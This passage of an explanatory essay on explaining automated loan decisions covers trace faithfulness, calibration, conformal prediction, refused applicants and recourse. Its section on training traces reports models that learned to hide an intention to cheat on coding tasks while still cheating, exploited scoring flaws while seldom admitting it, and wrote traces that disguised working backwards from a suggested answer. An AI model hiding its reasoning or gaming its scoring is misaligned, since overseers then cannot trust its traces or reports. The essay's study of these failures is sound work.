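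Arcuschin and colleagues concede that a question's wording might change which facts a model recalls, and that this alone could produce the contradictions. But they also found traces that kept the facts for one question and altered them for its reverse. They note that a faithful trace must pass the test, but that passing doesn't prove a trace is faithful. The invented lender could use the same method by asking its model both "Should we approve this loan?" and "Should we refuse it?" about the same file. If the model answers no to both, it is not reasoning from the file alone.

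A trace can also contain an honest-looking caveat that has no effect. *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) examined 48 traces by hand, all from cases where the model had first read a passage with limited relevance to the decision. In 25 of them, the model acknowledged the passage's limits and then used it anyway. In one trace, the model noted that a passage about proofreading showed a correlation, not a rule, then used it to justify publishing after a single proofread. In another, it recommended option B although the recorded answer was A. The 48 traces weren't a random sample, so the proportion may not hold elsewhere. But a statement that the area "shouldn't be decisive" doesn't give an applicant reason to believe that it wasn't.

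### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can sometimes compare a model's explanation of its answer with the calculation that produced it. In 2025 a team at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of internal signals gave the rough size of the sum and another gave its last digit, 5, and together they produced 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. That description matches explanations of addition in its training text, but it isn't how the model calculated the sum.

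That account was a self-explanation, so we learn little about traces from it alone. The same team had another example that involves traces directly. When the model was given a calculation too hard for it and a user's suggested answer, it worked backwards from that answer to choose an intermediate figure that would lead to it, but the written steps looked like a forward calculation.

Later work suggests that answers often form before the trace does. Arcuschin and colleagues could partly read a model's leaning towards yes or no from its internal signals before the reasoning began. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) reviews the research and compares three ideas: that reasoning happens in the visible text, that it happens in the internal states, and that it depends on extra computation rather than on either one in particular. It concludes that the second is the best default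 assumption, partly because changing the internal states directly can sometimes replace a written trace. It doesn't treat this as settled for every task, and it acknowledges that writing a trace often helps.

### Is a trace an explanation?

Barez and colleagues state one side of the dispute in the title of their 2025 paper, *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) takes a similar view of models that predict people's choices and write reasons for those choices. Written reasoning that helps predict a choice is better evidence than reasoning that merely sounds right, and it may suggest a useful mechanism, such as a dislike of losses. But it would count as an explanation only if tests showed that this mechanism produced the choice.

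*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replies that a trace can be faithful without mentioning a hint. It separates a hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the trace. In some examples, the hint led the model to write a false step or to stretch a term's meaning to fit the hinted answer, such as treating an "electrical path" as a physical path that had to stay clear. A careful reader of those traces could spot the error without learning that the hint caused it.

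Others defend traces on practical grounds. Young credits Baker and colleagues with the argument that a trace can be informative about what a model is doing without mirroring its internal calculation. The argument is strongest for hard tasks. A model can copy a hinted answer without any working, so the hint studies may show traces at their worst. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in 2025 that models nearly always mentioned a clue in their traces when they couldn't have used it without written working. Lanham and colleagues' algebra results are consistent with this.

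Both sides accept that traces leave things out, so they disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. They still dispute how much the omissions matter, which depends on the reader. A developer who notices that a trace uses a word too loosely has found a fault to investigate. But if a postcode led the hypothetical lender's model to call an ordinary income "insufficient", the applicant who reads the trace will be misled into trying to earn more.

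### Training traces to look good

Traces may become less informative if developers train them for appearance. Lanham and colleagues suggested in 2023 that training on human preferences might push a model to disguise reasoning that people would mark down. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI reported that when they penalised a model for traces that revealed an intention to cheat on coding tasks, it learned to hide the intention and went on cheating.

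Training that rewards only the final result doesn't seem to make traces complete either. In Chen and colleagues' study, according to Young, such training improved acknowledgement a little and then stopped helping. When models learned through this training to exploit a flaw in the scoring, they acknowledged it in their traces less than 2 per cent of the time.

A lender could create the same pressure without meaning to. If it sends traces to applicants and asks the developer to reduce complaints, the easiest fix is to train the model to write traces that upset fewer people. The postcode would be among the first things the model left out, and the lender's own staff would lose a chance to notice it. The developer could instead reward the model for mentioning factors that tests have shown to matter, as Cheah and colleagues did with self-explanations, but it would have to run those tests first.

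### Traces for auditors, checked statements for applicants

Suppose the invented lender runs an open model and kept the traces for the 200 files in its postcode test. Changing the postcode altered 70 recommendations, and the self-explanations mentioned the postcode in 14 of those 70 files. Suppose the traces mention it in 42 of the 70, and in 10 of the other 130.

An auditor who reads 20 of the 200 traces at random has a better than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one that mentions the postcode. The auditor can then change the postcode and rerun the files to see how much it matters. An applicant reads only one trace, and if the postcode made the difference in that case, there is a 40 per cent chance that the trace omits it. A mention doesn't prove that the postcode affected the decision either, since 10 of the 52 traces that mention it belong to files where changing it altered nothing.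 An auditor who finds no mention still has to test the postcode, because the model may use it without writing about it.

The lender should therefore let auditors read the traces in its evidence record, and have someone check the statement it sends to the affected person. For the invented applicant, the main part might read: "We used your income, your debt ratio, your time in your job and your postcode, which is on our list of high-loss areas. We ran your file 20 times and the system recommended approval once. When we changed your postcode to one that is not on the list, it recommended approval 17 times." Every claim in this example comes from the evidence record or from a test that a regulator could repeat.

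Herrewijnen and colleagues similarly consider self-explanations, including traces, useful for audits and debugging but insufficient alone when a system makes high-stakes decisions without oversight. They would let a language model put the findings of a more faithful method into plain words, but with a fixed format and a verification step, because models can omit or invent causes when they do this. The lender could have its model draft the statement, then check each figure and named factor against the record before sending it.

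Some systems avoid the difficulty by having the written steps determine the answer. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a model translates a question into a short computer program and ordinary software runs the program to get the answer. The method doesn't suit open-ended judgements, but the lender could use a simple version. The language model would read the payslips and letters and enter the income, debt ratio and years in the job, and the old formula would calculate the score. The applicant could check the model's entries against the payslips.

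## Stating uncertainty, unknowns and limits

The statement drafted for the invented applicant includes the fact that the system recommended approval in one run out of 20. The other 19 runs don't justify the lender saying "95 per cent confident", because they only measure how consistently the system recommends refusal, and a system can be consistently wrong. A confidence figure is worth disclosing only if someone has compared earlier figures of the same kind with what happened afterwards.

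### What a stated risk has to mean

Suppose the invented lender converts each score from its formula into a risk that the borrower will default within a year: 5 per cent for scores of 65 or more, 10 per cent for 55 to 64 and 20 per cent for 45 to 54. The 20 per cent figure means that about 20 of every 100 borrowers given it will default. It can't be right or wrong about one borrower, who will either default or not. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen.

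*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that calibration is separate from accuracy. A forecaster who always claims 70 per cent confidence and is right 70 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but the stated confidence doesn't help anyone tell which forecasts to trust. Similarly, a lender that gave every borrower the average risk of default would be calibrated, but its scores wouldn't distinguish safer borrowers from riskier ones.

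The lender should check a figure against the outcomes of cases that it didn't use to build the system before calling the figure validated. Those cases should be recent, numerous and similar to the one it is explaining. The lender also has to name the event and the period the figure covers, because the risk of one late payment is much higher than the risk of default.

### Checking 1,000 invented loans

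The lender fitted its formula to loans from 2018 to 2023, so it runs the check on 1,000 loans that it granted in 2024 and followed for a year.

| Score | Stated risk | Loans | Defaults | Observed rate | Share of loans × gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 65 or more | 5% | 500 | 20 | 4% | 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 |
| 55 to 64 | 10% | 300 | 36 | 12% | 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.006 |
| 45 to 54 | 20% | 200 | 50 | 25% | 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.010 |
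| All | | 1,000 | 106 | 10.6% | 0.021 |

The total in the last column is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

ECE = Σ (loans in the group ÷ all loans) × |observed rate − stated risk|

On average, the stated risks were off by 2.1 percentage points. The error was largest for the riskiest borrowers, but the average partly hides this because they make up only a fifth of the loans. The result depends on how the lender forms the groups. If it had combined the two safer groups, the overestimate in one would have nearly cancelled the underestimate in the other, and the average error (ECE) would have fallen to 1.1 percentage points without any change in the predictions. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense complain that researchers rarely justify their choice of groups.

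The Brier score, which needs no grouping, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a default and 0 for a repayment. Lower scores are better. The invented risks have a Brier score of 0.089. Giving all 1,000 borrowers the average risk of 10.6 per cent would reduce the ECE to zero but worsen the Brier score to 0.095, because the lender could no longer tell safer borrowers from riskier ones.

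With 50 defaults in 200 loans, the observed rate is itself uncertain. The usual approximation for a 95 per cent range is:

0.25 ± 1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 200) = 0.25 ± 0.06

The range is about 19 to 31 per cent, which includes the lender's stated 20 per cent. The ranges for the other two groups also include their stated risks. Even perfectly calibrated risks would produce an ECE of about 0.013 by chance on 1,000 loans like these. If the riskiest group had 2,000 loans and the same default rate, the range would narrow to 23 to 27 per cent, and the lender would know that 20 per cent was too low.

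For now, the lender could give a borrower in that group the count: "50 of the 200 borrowers with scores like yours defaulted within a year." If the lender changes the stated risk to 25 per cent, it has to check the new figure on other loans, because the figure came from these 200.

### A guarantee about the average case

Conformal prediction is another way to express uncertainty. It turns a model's probabilities into a list of possible outcomes, and the list contains the true outcome at a rate the user chooses. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the method for any kind of model. For loans, with 99 past cases and a target of 90 per cent, it works like this:

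1. Set aside 99 past cases with known outcomes that the model has never processed.
2. Give each case an error score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. A borrower with a stated risk of 20 per cent scores 0.8 after defaulting and 0.2 after repaying.
3. Sort the error scores and find the right position, which is (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. Take the 90th smallest score as the limit.
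4. For a new applicant, list every outcome whose error score would not exceed the limit.

The method works because the new case is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being among the first 90. When the multiplication doesn't give a whole number, the user rounds up.

Suppose 11 of the 99 borrowers defaulted and the limit is 0.8. An outcome is then listed if the model gives it a probability of at least 0.2. For someone with a stated default risk of 5 or 10 per cent, the list is "repay". For someone with a stated default risk of 20 per cent, it is "repay or default", so the system can't predict which.

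The guarantee holds however poor the model is, though *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that a poor model produces very long lists. The guarantee also holds only on average across cases. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population in which 90 per cent of people belong to group A and 10 per cent to group B. Lists that always include the correct answer for group A but never for group B would still meet a 90 per cent target.

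The invented loans have a milder version of the same problem. At the default rates in the table, the lists would contain the true outcome for 96 per cent of the safest borrowers, 88 per cent of the middle group and all of the riskiest. The overall rate is 94 per cent, but the middle group falls short of the 90 per cent target. An applicant who reads "correct for at least 90 per cent of applicants" will probably assume this holds for people like them.

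In general, no method can guarantee the target rate for every individual, so the lender has to measure how far each group's rate is from the target. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) addresses this problem. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) compared two methods on questions about inventions and landmarks. Both met the target on average, but only one came close to it within each topic.

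The number of past cases also affects how close the true rate is to the target. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using about 1,000, which typically keeps the true rate between 88 and 92 per cent when the target is 90. By the same calculation, with 99 cases it could range from about 83 to 95 per cent.

### People whose loans never happened

All 1,000 borrowers in the check scored at least 45, and the invented applicant scored 33. The lender could extend its scale downwards in more than one way. If the risk keeps doubling with every ten-point band, the applicant's risk is 80 per cent. If the increase from one band to the next keeps growing by five percentage points, it is 55 per cent. Both patterns fit the stated risks of 5, 10 and 20 per cent exactly, and the lender has no outcomes at such low scores to show which is right.

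A lender's own records don't show whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research in which tests on approved applicants misrepresented both the accuracy and the fairness of lending algorithms. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) analyses the records of a German bank that received 9,780 applications and accepted 4,000, of which 169 (4.2 per cent) ended in default. The default rate for all applicants would be 1.7 per cent if none of the refused applicants would have defaulted, and 61 per cent if all of them would have. Both extremes are implausible, but the bank's repayment records can't rule them out.

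In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) measured how misleading it can be to test a scoring model only on accepted applicants. In a simulation, a model seemed to let through 1.4 per cent bad loans when they tested it on previously accepted applicants, but 21 per cent on a sample of all applicants. They also had records from Monedo, a real lender that had approved some loans at random, so they could check their estimates against applicants a scorecard would have refused.

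Researchers tested a way to correct for the unknown outcomes of refused applicants when evaluating a credit-scoring model. The correction estimates each refused applicant's chance of defaulting, for example from the current scoring model, then repeatedly draws outcomes at random from those estimates and averages the results. The researchers used it to estimate how often the model ranks a defaulter as riskier than someone who repays. That estimate was typically wrong by 0.12 when refused applicants were left out, and by 0.01 with the correction. Even rather poor guesses about the refused applicants worked better than leaving them out. The correction was less accurate in simulations where staff overrode the scores for reasons that the data didn't record.

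In the same study, treating every applicant the lender had refused as a defaulter was the worst of ten ways to train a scoring model. So a refusal letter shouldn't imply that the applicant would have failed to repay.

*Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) calculates the range of results that the records allow, given an explicit limit on how much refused applicants may differ from accepted ones with the same characteristics. Suppose half of the accepted applicants of some type defaulted, and the lender assumes that the odds of default for refused applicants of that type are between half and twice as high. The default rate among those refused applicants then lies between a third and two thirds. More data of the same kind won't narrow this range, and the assumed limit has to come from outside the records.

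This method requires that every type of applicant had some chance of acceptance. The invented lender's fixed cut-off gave someone with a score of 33 no chance, so the lender would have to approve a few such people at random, as Monedo did. That costs money, but the lender can choose which applicants to start with. Mansouri hid some known loan repayments and then revealed about 16 per cent of them. Revealing the ones his method ranked as most useful removed a median of 61 per cent of the uncertainty he was measuring, compared with 16 per cent for a random choice.

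### Changed conditions and small groups

Calibration and conformal prediction both assume that new cases resemble the old ones. If unemployment has risen since 2024, the lender's risk estimates may all be too low, and it won't have a full year of results until a year after the change. It can get an earlier warning by comparing missed payments in the first three months with those of previous years. In the meantime, it should tell borrowers when it granted the loans behind its figures.

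Language models are also less well calibrated on unfamiliar material. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an expected calibration error of 17.6 percentage points on familiar kinds of question and 30.5 on unfamiliar ones. These figures are for a measure that averages the model's stated confidence over the answers that agree. Extra calibration training reduced the errors to 9.7 and 18.2, but the error on unfamiliar questions was still almost twice as large.

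Estimates for small groups are also uncertain. Suppose ten of the 1,000 borrowers live in areas that the lender has since added to its high-loss list, and two of them defaulted. The observed rate is 20 per cent, but with so few cases the range runs from about 6 to 51 per cent. That is too wide to show whether the list identifies areas where borrowers are more likely to default.

The lender could run conformal prediction separately for each group, which Angelopoulos and Bates discuss as a way to give every group the same guarantee. But a group of eight has too few cases for a 90 per cent target. The method needs the ninth smallest score, because 9 × 0.9 = 8.1 rounds up to 9, and the group has only eight. The list therefore has to include every outcome, and the lender can only admit that it doesn't know which one to expect.

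### How sure a language model is

To check a language model's confidence, a lender must first decide what counts as a correct answer. If the model read an income from a payslip, someone can look at the payslip. If it recommended a refusal, no outcome will show whether it was right, so the lender can't validate a figure such as "90 per cent sure" unless it defines correctness another way, such as agreement with its written policy.

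Where a correct answer exists, the lender can choose from three signals of the model's confidence. It can have the model write a figure alongside its answer, read the probability the model gave to the words of the answer (if the developer provides it), or ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that different signals from the same model aren't interchangeable, so anyone who claims that a model is well calibrated should name the signal they used.

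Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, compared the first two signals, stated confidence and word probabilities, on five small open models and four sets of questions. Stated confidence had an average ECE of 0.43, and word probabilities 0.31. But the probability of an answer depends on the text before it. The same answers had an average probability of 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had produced them, which also asked for a confidence figure. This change of prompt reversed which signal was better calibrated in eight of the 20 combinations of model and question set. A calibration result is therefore valid only for the prompt used.

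How consistently a model gives the same answer is the easiest signal for a lender to collect, but it can be badly misleading. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) describes a study in which 53 people each put difficult questions to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, 50 times per question. On multiple-choice science questions, the largest model gave the same answer at least 80 per cent of the time in 77 per cent of cases, and in 48 per cent of those the answer was wrong. It was more consistent than a smaller model but no more accurate. These models date from 2025, but a smaller check on newer Claude models found the same tendency.

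| Signal | ECE in Kim and Kang | ECE in Ding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Figure the model writes | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.31 | Not tested |
| Agreement across repeated answers | Not tested | 0.30 |
| Model's rating of whether a given answer is true | Not tested | 0.39 |

The columns come from different models and questions, so only comparisons within a column mean much. Ding's figures come from 50 questions, or 39 for the written figure, and the differences are too small to show which signal is best. Combining the signals reduced the ECE to 0.13 on the same small sample.

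Results for newer models vary widely with the task. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions and scored their stated confidence. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, at 0.103, about the same as one human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. Guessing at random and always claiming 25 per cent confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. The paper also concludes that the most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, but the evidence for this is weak. It rests on a difference between the top two models' scores that disappears when they are rounded to three decimals, and the Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration.

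On questions about documents, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a stated confidence of about 98 per cent but was right about 82 per cent of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was nearly calibrated on clean documents and slightly overconfident when the evidence was buried in other material, as it often is in a loan file. On logical proofs, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports calibration errors of 0.12 to 0.13 for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5.

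*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest error. The researchers gave ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra 100 unsolved conjectures in geometry. On average it claimed a 62 per cent chance of settling each one, but it settled about 10 per cent. Its Brier score was 0.351 (lower is better), whereas a constant estimate of 10 per cent would have scored about 0.09. It did tend to give higher probabilities to the problems it went on to solve.

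That last finding suggests that a lender could use the model's stated confidence to sort answers into groups, then work out the probability for each group from its own records. Suppose the model gives at least 90 per cent confidence for 400 of its payslip readings, and staff who check them find 340 correct. The lender should then report 85 per cent for that group, whatever the model wrote. It has to do this itself, because Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

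### Percentages and words like "likely"

Words for probability are easy to read, but people disagree about what they mean. In 1964 Sherman Kent, an American intelligence analyst, described a report that had called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on that wording what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. Readers also tend to take strong words to mean probabilities closer to 50 per cent than intended. In a 2009 study of wording from the UN's climate panel, Budescu, Broomell and Por found that people took "very likely", which the panel defines as more than 90 per cent, to mean considerably less. Printing the numbers next to the words brought readers closer to the intended meaning.

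Numbers can mislead in a different way, because people may not know what a percentage is a percentage of. In 2005 Gigerenzer and colleagues asked people in five cities about a 30 per cent chance of rain tomorrow. Many thought it would rain for 30 per cent of the day or over 30 per cent of the area, when it means that rain falls on about three in ten days like tomorrow. Similarly, a borrower might think "a 20 per cent default risk" means failing to repay a fifth of the loan.

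A count of similar people avoids both problems. "Of 200 borrowers with scores like yours, 50 defaulted within a year" specifies the group, the event and the period. The lender can add a word such as "fairly high" as long as it uses the same word for the same range in every letter. It also has to check the tone of any text a language model writes. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite research in which people tended to act on wrong answers that sounded confident and to double-check right ones that sounded hesitant, so the wording can mislead borrowers even when the number is stated carefully.

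### When the system should decline

Sometimes the most accurate output is no recommendation. The US standards institute calls for this in its principle on knowledge limits, but language models have had little incentive to learn it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite the argument of Kalai and colleagues that most tests score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a model that guesses will outscore one that answers "I don't know" when it is unsure. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite earlier research in which training models to reason made them worse at declining to answer. In their own test, most refusals on one type of question occurred because models wouldn't reproduce copyrighted text, so a refusal isn't a reliable sign of doubt.

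The lender should therefore write its own rules for declining and apply them outside the model. The system might pass a case to a loan officer when:

- an item it needs is missing, or two sources contradict each other
- the case is unlike those in the lender's checks
- repeated runs on the same file give different recommendations more often than a set limit
- the conformal list contains both outcomes.

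Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense suggest declining to answer when the uncertainty comes from the question itself and looking for more information when it comes from ignorance. Looking for more information suits lending well, since a lender can ask for a missing payslip. Declining to answer doesn't suit lending, because anyone can lose their job after taking out a loan, and a lender that declined for that reason would never decide any application.

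Declining to decide works best for a lender that can afford to have staff review the cases instead. If the invented lender referred everyone with a score of 45 to 54, the default rate among the remaining 800 borrowers would be 7 per cent instead of 10.6. But if loan officers had to review a fifth of its 100,000 applications a year, at 15 minutes each, the work would take 5,000 hours, or about three full-time staff. Referral also delays decisions, and if one group has unusual cases more often, that group will wait longer.

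The lender has never checked its risk estimates on anyone who scored below 45, so the rule about unfamiliar cases, strictly applied, would stop it from refusing anybody automatically. A loan officer has no outcome data for these applicants either, but can ask about savings or past repayments, which the formula ignores. If the lender keeps refusing them automatically, it should at least disclose that it hasn't tested this part of its scale.

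### What no probability covers

A calibrated risk reflects only the information the system had and the people whose outcomes the lender knows. The lender has to explain in words what is missing, and vague wording can hide it. The examples below are invented, and the third assumes the lender has replaced its formula with a language model.

| What is unknown or left out | Bad wording | Good wording |
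| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing data | "We assessed all available information." | "We did not ask about your savings or past repayments, so they did not count for or against you." |
| Untested populations | "We test our system rigorously." | "We checked our risk figures on 1,000 borrowers. All of them scored 45 or more, so we do not know how accurate the figures are for a score of 33." |
| Factors the lender couldn't identify | "The system considered your whole profile." | "Your postcode made the biggest difference of the four items we tested. Something in your employer's letter may also have counted, but we could not find out what." |
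| Information withheld | "We cannot say more for security reasons." | "Your area is on our high-loss list. We have not sent you the full list because we regard it as a trade secret. The data protection authority can examine it and decide whether you may see it." |
| No recommendation | "We are unable to offer you a loan at this time." | "Our system could not assess your application because we received two different figures for your debts. We have not refused it. A loan officer will decide by 12 March." |

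A statement about missing data should give the reason recorded in the evidence record and explain whether the missing item could have changed the result. If the credit agency hadn't supplied the applicant's debt ratio, the score would have been 48 minus half the ratio. The lender could then write, "You would have qualified only if your debt ratio was 6 per cent or less." The formula doesn't include savings, though, so only a person could take them into account.

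For untested populations, the number of cases is more informative than an assurance. An applicant who reads "Ten borrowers from areas like yours, two of whom defaulted" can judge how little the lender knows.

Factors that an explanation couldn't identify are the hardest to describe, but the lender can still test whether they exist. It replaces the income, debts, job length and postcode in the applicant's file with those of someone the model nearly always approves, leaves everything else unchanged, and runs the model on the file 20 times. If the model still recommends refusal in eight runs, something other than those four items is affecting it, and the letter should say so.

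Explanation methods can also leave things unexplained. Feature attributions may change sharply between similar people, and Günther and colleagues warn doctors about this on their explanation card. Beside each patient's attribution for age, the card shows how much the prediction rises or falls when the age of each of the 50 most similar patients changes. If the results are widely scattered, the doctor can see that the attribution is no guide to the effect of age. Günther and colleagues argue that whoever provides an explanation should give such warnings, because readers can't be expected to notice the problem themselves.

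An explanation that withholds information should give the reason and name someone who can check what was withheld. The lender should also distinguish between information it keeps from the system and information it keeps from the applicant. It keeps the applicant's nationality from the system so that nationality can't affect the score, and it keeps the full postcode list from the applicant to protect its business. If a letter says only "we did not use or disclose certain information", the applicant can't tell whether the information was withheld as a safeguard or as a trade secret.

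## Giving people a way to correct the decision

Suppose the invented lender's refusal letter now includes the postcode, the 12 points and the score of 33. The applicant can respond in four ways, depending on what went wrong, if anything did. Each requires the explanation to provide different information.

| Route | What the explanation has to supply | What the invented applicant might say |
| --- | --- | --- |
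| Correct the data | Every value the system used and where it came from | "That is my old address." |
| Contest how the lender used the data | What each factor did, and the evidence for using it | "Why do my neighbours' defaults cost me 12 points?" |
| Ask a person to decide again | What the system left out, and who can change the result | "You never asked about my savings." |
| Change circumstances and reapply | What would lead to approval, and for how long | "Should I pay off the car first?" |

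European law supports correction, contest and human review in many automated decisions, but has little to say about advice for a new application.

### An old address

In the invented example, the application form filled in the applicant's address from an enquiry three years earlier. The applicant has since moved to an unlisted postcode but didn't notice the old address. They send the lender a tenancy agreement, and an employee corrects that one field and reruns the formula. The score rises from 33 to 45, and the applicant gets the loan a day later.

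When rerunning the case, the lender should correct only the wrong item and keep the rest as it was on the day of the original decision, since the applicant is asking for the decision they should have had. The corrected score of 45 is exactly the pass mark, so if the employee also fetched a new debt ratio, and it had risen from 30 to 31 per cent, the score would be 44.5 and the lender would refuse again.

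Sometimes the error is in a value that the system calculated. PPC Land (2026) describes a Dutchman named Jason, whom a housing system never invited to viewings because it had miscalculated his income. He discovered this only by requesting his data. In a survey of 1,480 Dutch residents, only 36 per cent thought that an algorithm was a probable cause of a situation like Jason's, so most people in his position might never have requested theirs. A letter should therefore list calculated values as well as the facts that the person supplied.

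Errors in credit files are common enough to make checking worthwhile. In a 2012 study of about 1,000 American consumers, the Federal Trade Commission found that one in five had an error that a credit agency corrected after a dispute. About one in 20 had errors serious enough to mean worse loan terms.

### Contesting the list

If the address is right, the applicant can still object to the list, but that objection needs evidence a corrected record can't supply, such as how many borrowers in the area defaulted. In this invented example, the lender's check included too few borrowers from newly listed areas to show that those areas are riskier. An applicant from one of them who knew this would have a good argument against the list.

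The complaint also has to reach someone who can change the list. A loan officer may be able to make an exception for one person, but if the complaint is valid, everyone in the area deserves the same result.

### Twelve more points

If the address is current and the lender keeps the list, the applicant needs 12 more points. Eight years in the job, a debt ratio of 6 per cent or an income of 70,000 euros would each be enough. Few people can raise their income by 75 per cent to get a loan, and someone who could cut their debt payments by four fifths might not need one. Waiting six more years to reach eight in the job takes no special effort, but that is a long time to wait for a loan, and the applicant has to keep the job.

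A combination of changes is the only option that looks like a plan many people could follow, and even that depends on a pay rise. After two more years in the job, with a debt ratio of 18 per cent and an income of 45,000 euros, the score would be 40 + 18 − 9 + 8 − 12 = 45. Moving to an unlisted area would be quicker, but a lender can hardly advise people to leave home because of its own list.

The figure of 70,000 euros is also too high if the debt ratio means the share of income spent on debt payments. The applicant now pays 12,000 euros a year out of 40,000. If their income rose and the payments stayed the same, the ratio would fall, and they would reach 45 points at an income of about 58,300 euros. The lender calculated its figure as if the applicant would take on more debt as their pay rose.

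### What makes advice possible to follow

Researchers call this kind of help algorithmic recourse. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, define recourse as a person's ability to get the result they want from a fixed model by changing things they can change. Their software, which works on models that add up weighted factors, solves this problem:

minimise cost(a), such that the model approves x + a, and a is a change this person can make

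The software lists several changes to the person's case that would each reverse the refusal. Limits on these changes rule out becoming younger, losing a doctorate or holding half a credit card. In a made-up example, the person could reduce their credit cards from five to three, cut their debt from 3,250 to 1,000 dollars, or open both a savings account and a retirement account. If the software finds nothing, it has proved that no permitted change would work.

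Some people have no way to get approved, even when anyone can read the model. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) gives an example in which the most accurate model rejects everyone aged 60 or over, no matter how much they have saved. The invented formula avoids this because income has no upper limit, so a high enough income always brings approval. Ustun and his co-authors consider such recourse superficial if it requires a drastic change, such as going from 50,000 dollars a year to a million.

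An accurate list of reasons may not help either. Cheon and colleagues examined one person whom a credit model had refused. The four factors with the largest SHAP scores included the person's age, and changing any of the four, where possible, would not have reversed the decision. Changing monthly income or the number of credit lines would have. Cheon and colleagues propose ranking factors by responsiveness, the share of possible changes to one factor alone that would bring approval. In their small example, someone with three loans would be approved with two or none but refused with one, so the number of loans scores two thirds.

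Responsiveness shows what would help next time, which may differ from what led to the decision. In the example above, a letter that listed only responsive factors would leave out age, even if age was the main reason for the refusal. The letter should therefore list both the responsive factors and the reasons for the decision. Cheon and colleagues suggest withholding the explanation from people who can't change the outcome and alerting developers or regulators instead. That seems wrong, because those people may still have an error to correct or a rule to contest. American lenders couldn't withhold it anyway, since they have to disclose every principal reason.

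### When the advice stops working

Advice can stop working when a lender updates its model. Two studies measured how often advice from standard methods still led to approval after an update. The figures below are for logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted factors much as the invented formula does.

| Study | Data | What changed | Advice that still worked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
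| *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) | German loans | Errors in the data corrected | 53–54% |
| *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* | Californian small-business loans | Later years of data | 16–31% |
| Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020) | German loans | Errors in the data corrected | 92–96% |
| Rawal and colleagues | American bail decisions | Data from two years later | 2–3% |

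The two studies got very different results for German loans, although they used the same two methods of generating advice. In the 2021 study, the rate also varied widely between repeated runs. On the bail data, more than 99 per cent of the advice still worked with models that combine many small trees, but almost none did with logistic regression. A lender therefore can't rely on a published rate, but it can measure its own by running the cases it advised people to aim for through the new model before releasing it.

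Rawal and colleagues also showed mathematically why the advice that requires the least effort is the most likely to fail: it tends to take a person only just past the threshold for a favorable decision. Even a small change to the model can make advice fail. *Coverage-Validity-Aware Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) cites research in which this happened after developers retrained a model from a different random start or without one data point.

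Conditions around the applicant can also change while they follow the advice. In *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024) point out that earning a degree takes years and that its effect on salary comes even later. They prove that when conditions follow a trend, the best advice depends on when the person finishes following it. Asking for new advice at that point doesn't solve the problem, because following it also takes time.

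Advice can also fail because too many people follow it. Suppose a fund can afford 400 loans and 1,000 people apply. If 200 of those it refused then reach the old pass mark, 600 people qualify for 400 loans and the mark has to rise. Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, simulated this with four real datasets and two artificial ones. Advice to reach the old mark took people effort to follow but hardly improved their chances over doing nothing. Higher targets worked better but took more effort. In one test, the method advised 84 per cent of the eligible men to act but only 67 per cent of the eligible women, because it wasn't required to treat them equally. The invented lender approves everyone with 45 points, so it avoids the problem unless its money runs out, but an employer with one vacancy can't avoid it.

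### Who should bear the risk of an update

One remedy is to ask people to change more than the current model requires. The 2021 study's method allows for a range of future models, and its advice still worked after the update in 94 per cent of the German cases and 98 per cent of the Californian ones. On the German loans, however, the advice required at least three times as much change.

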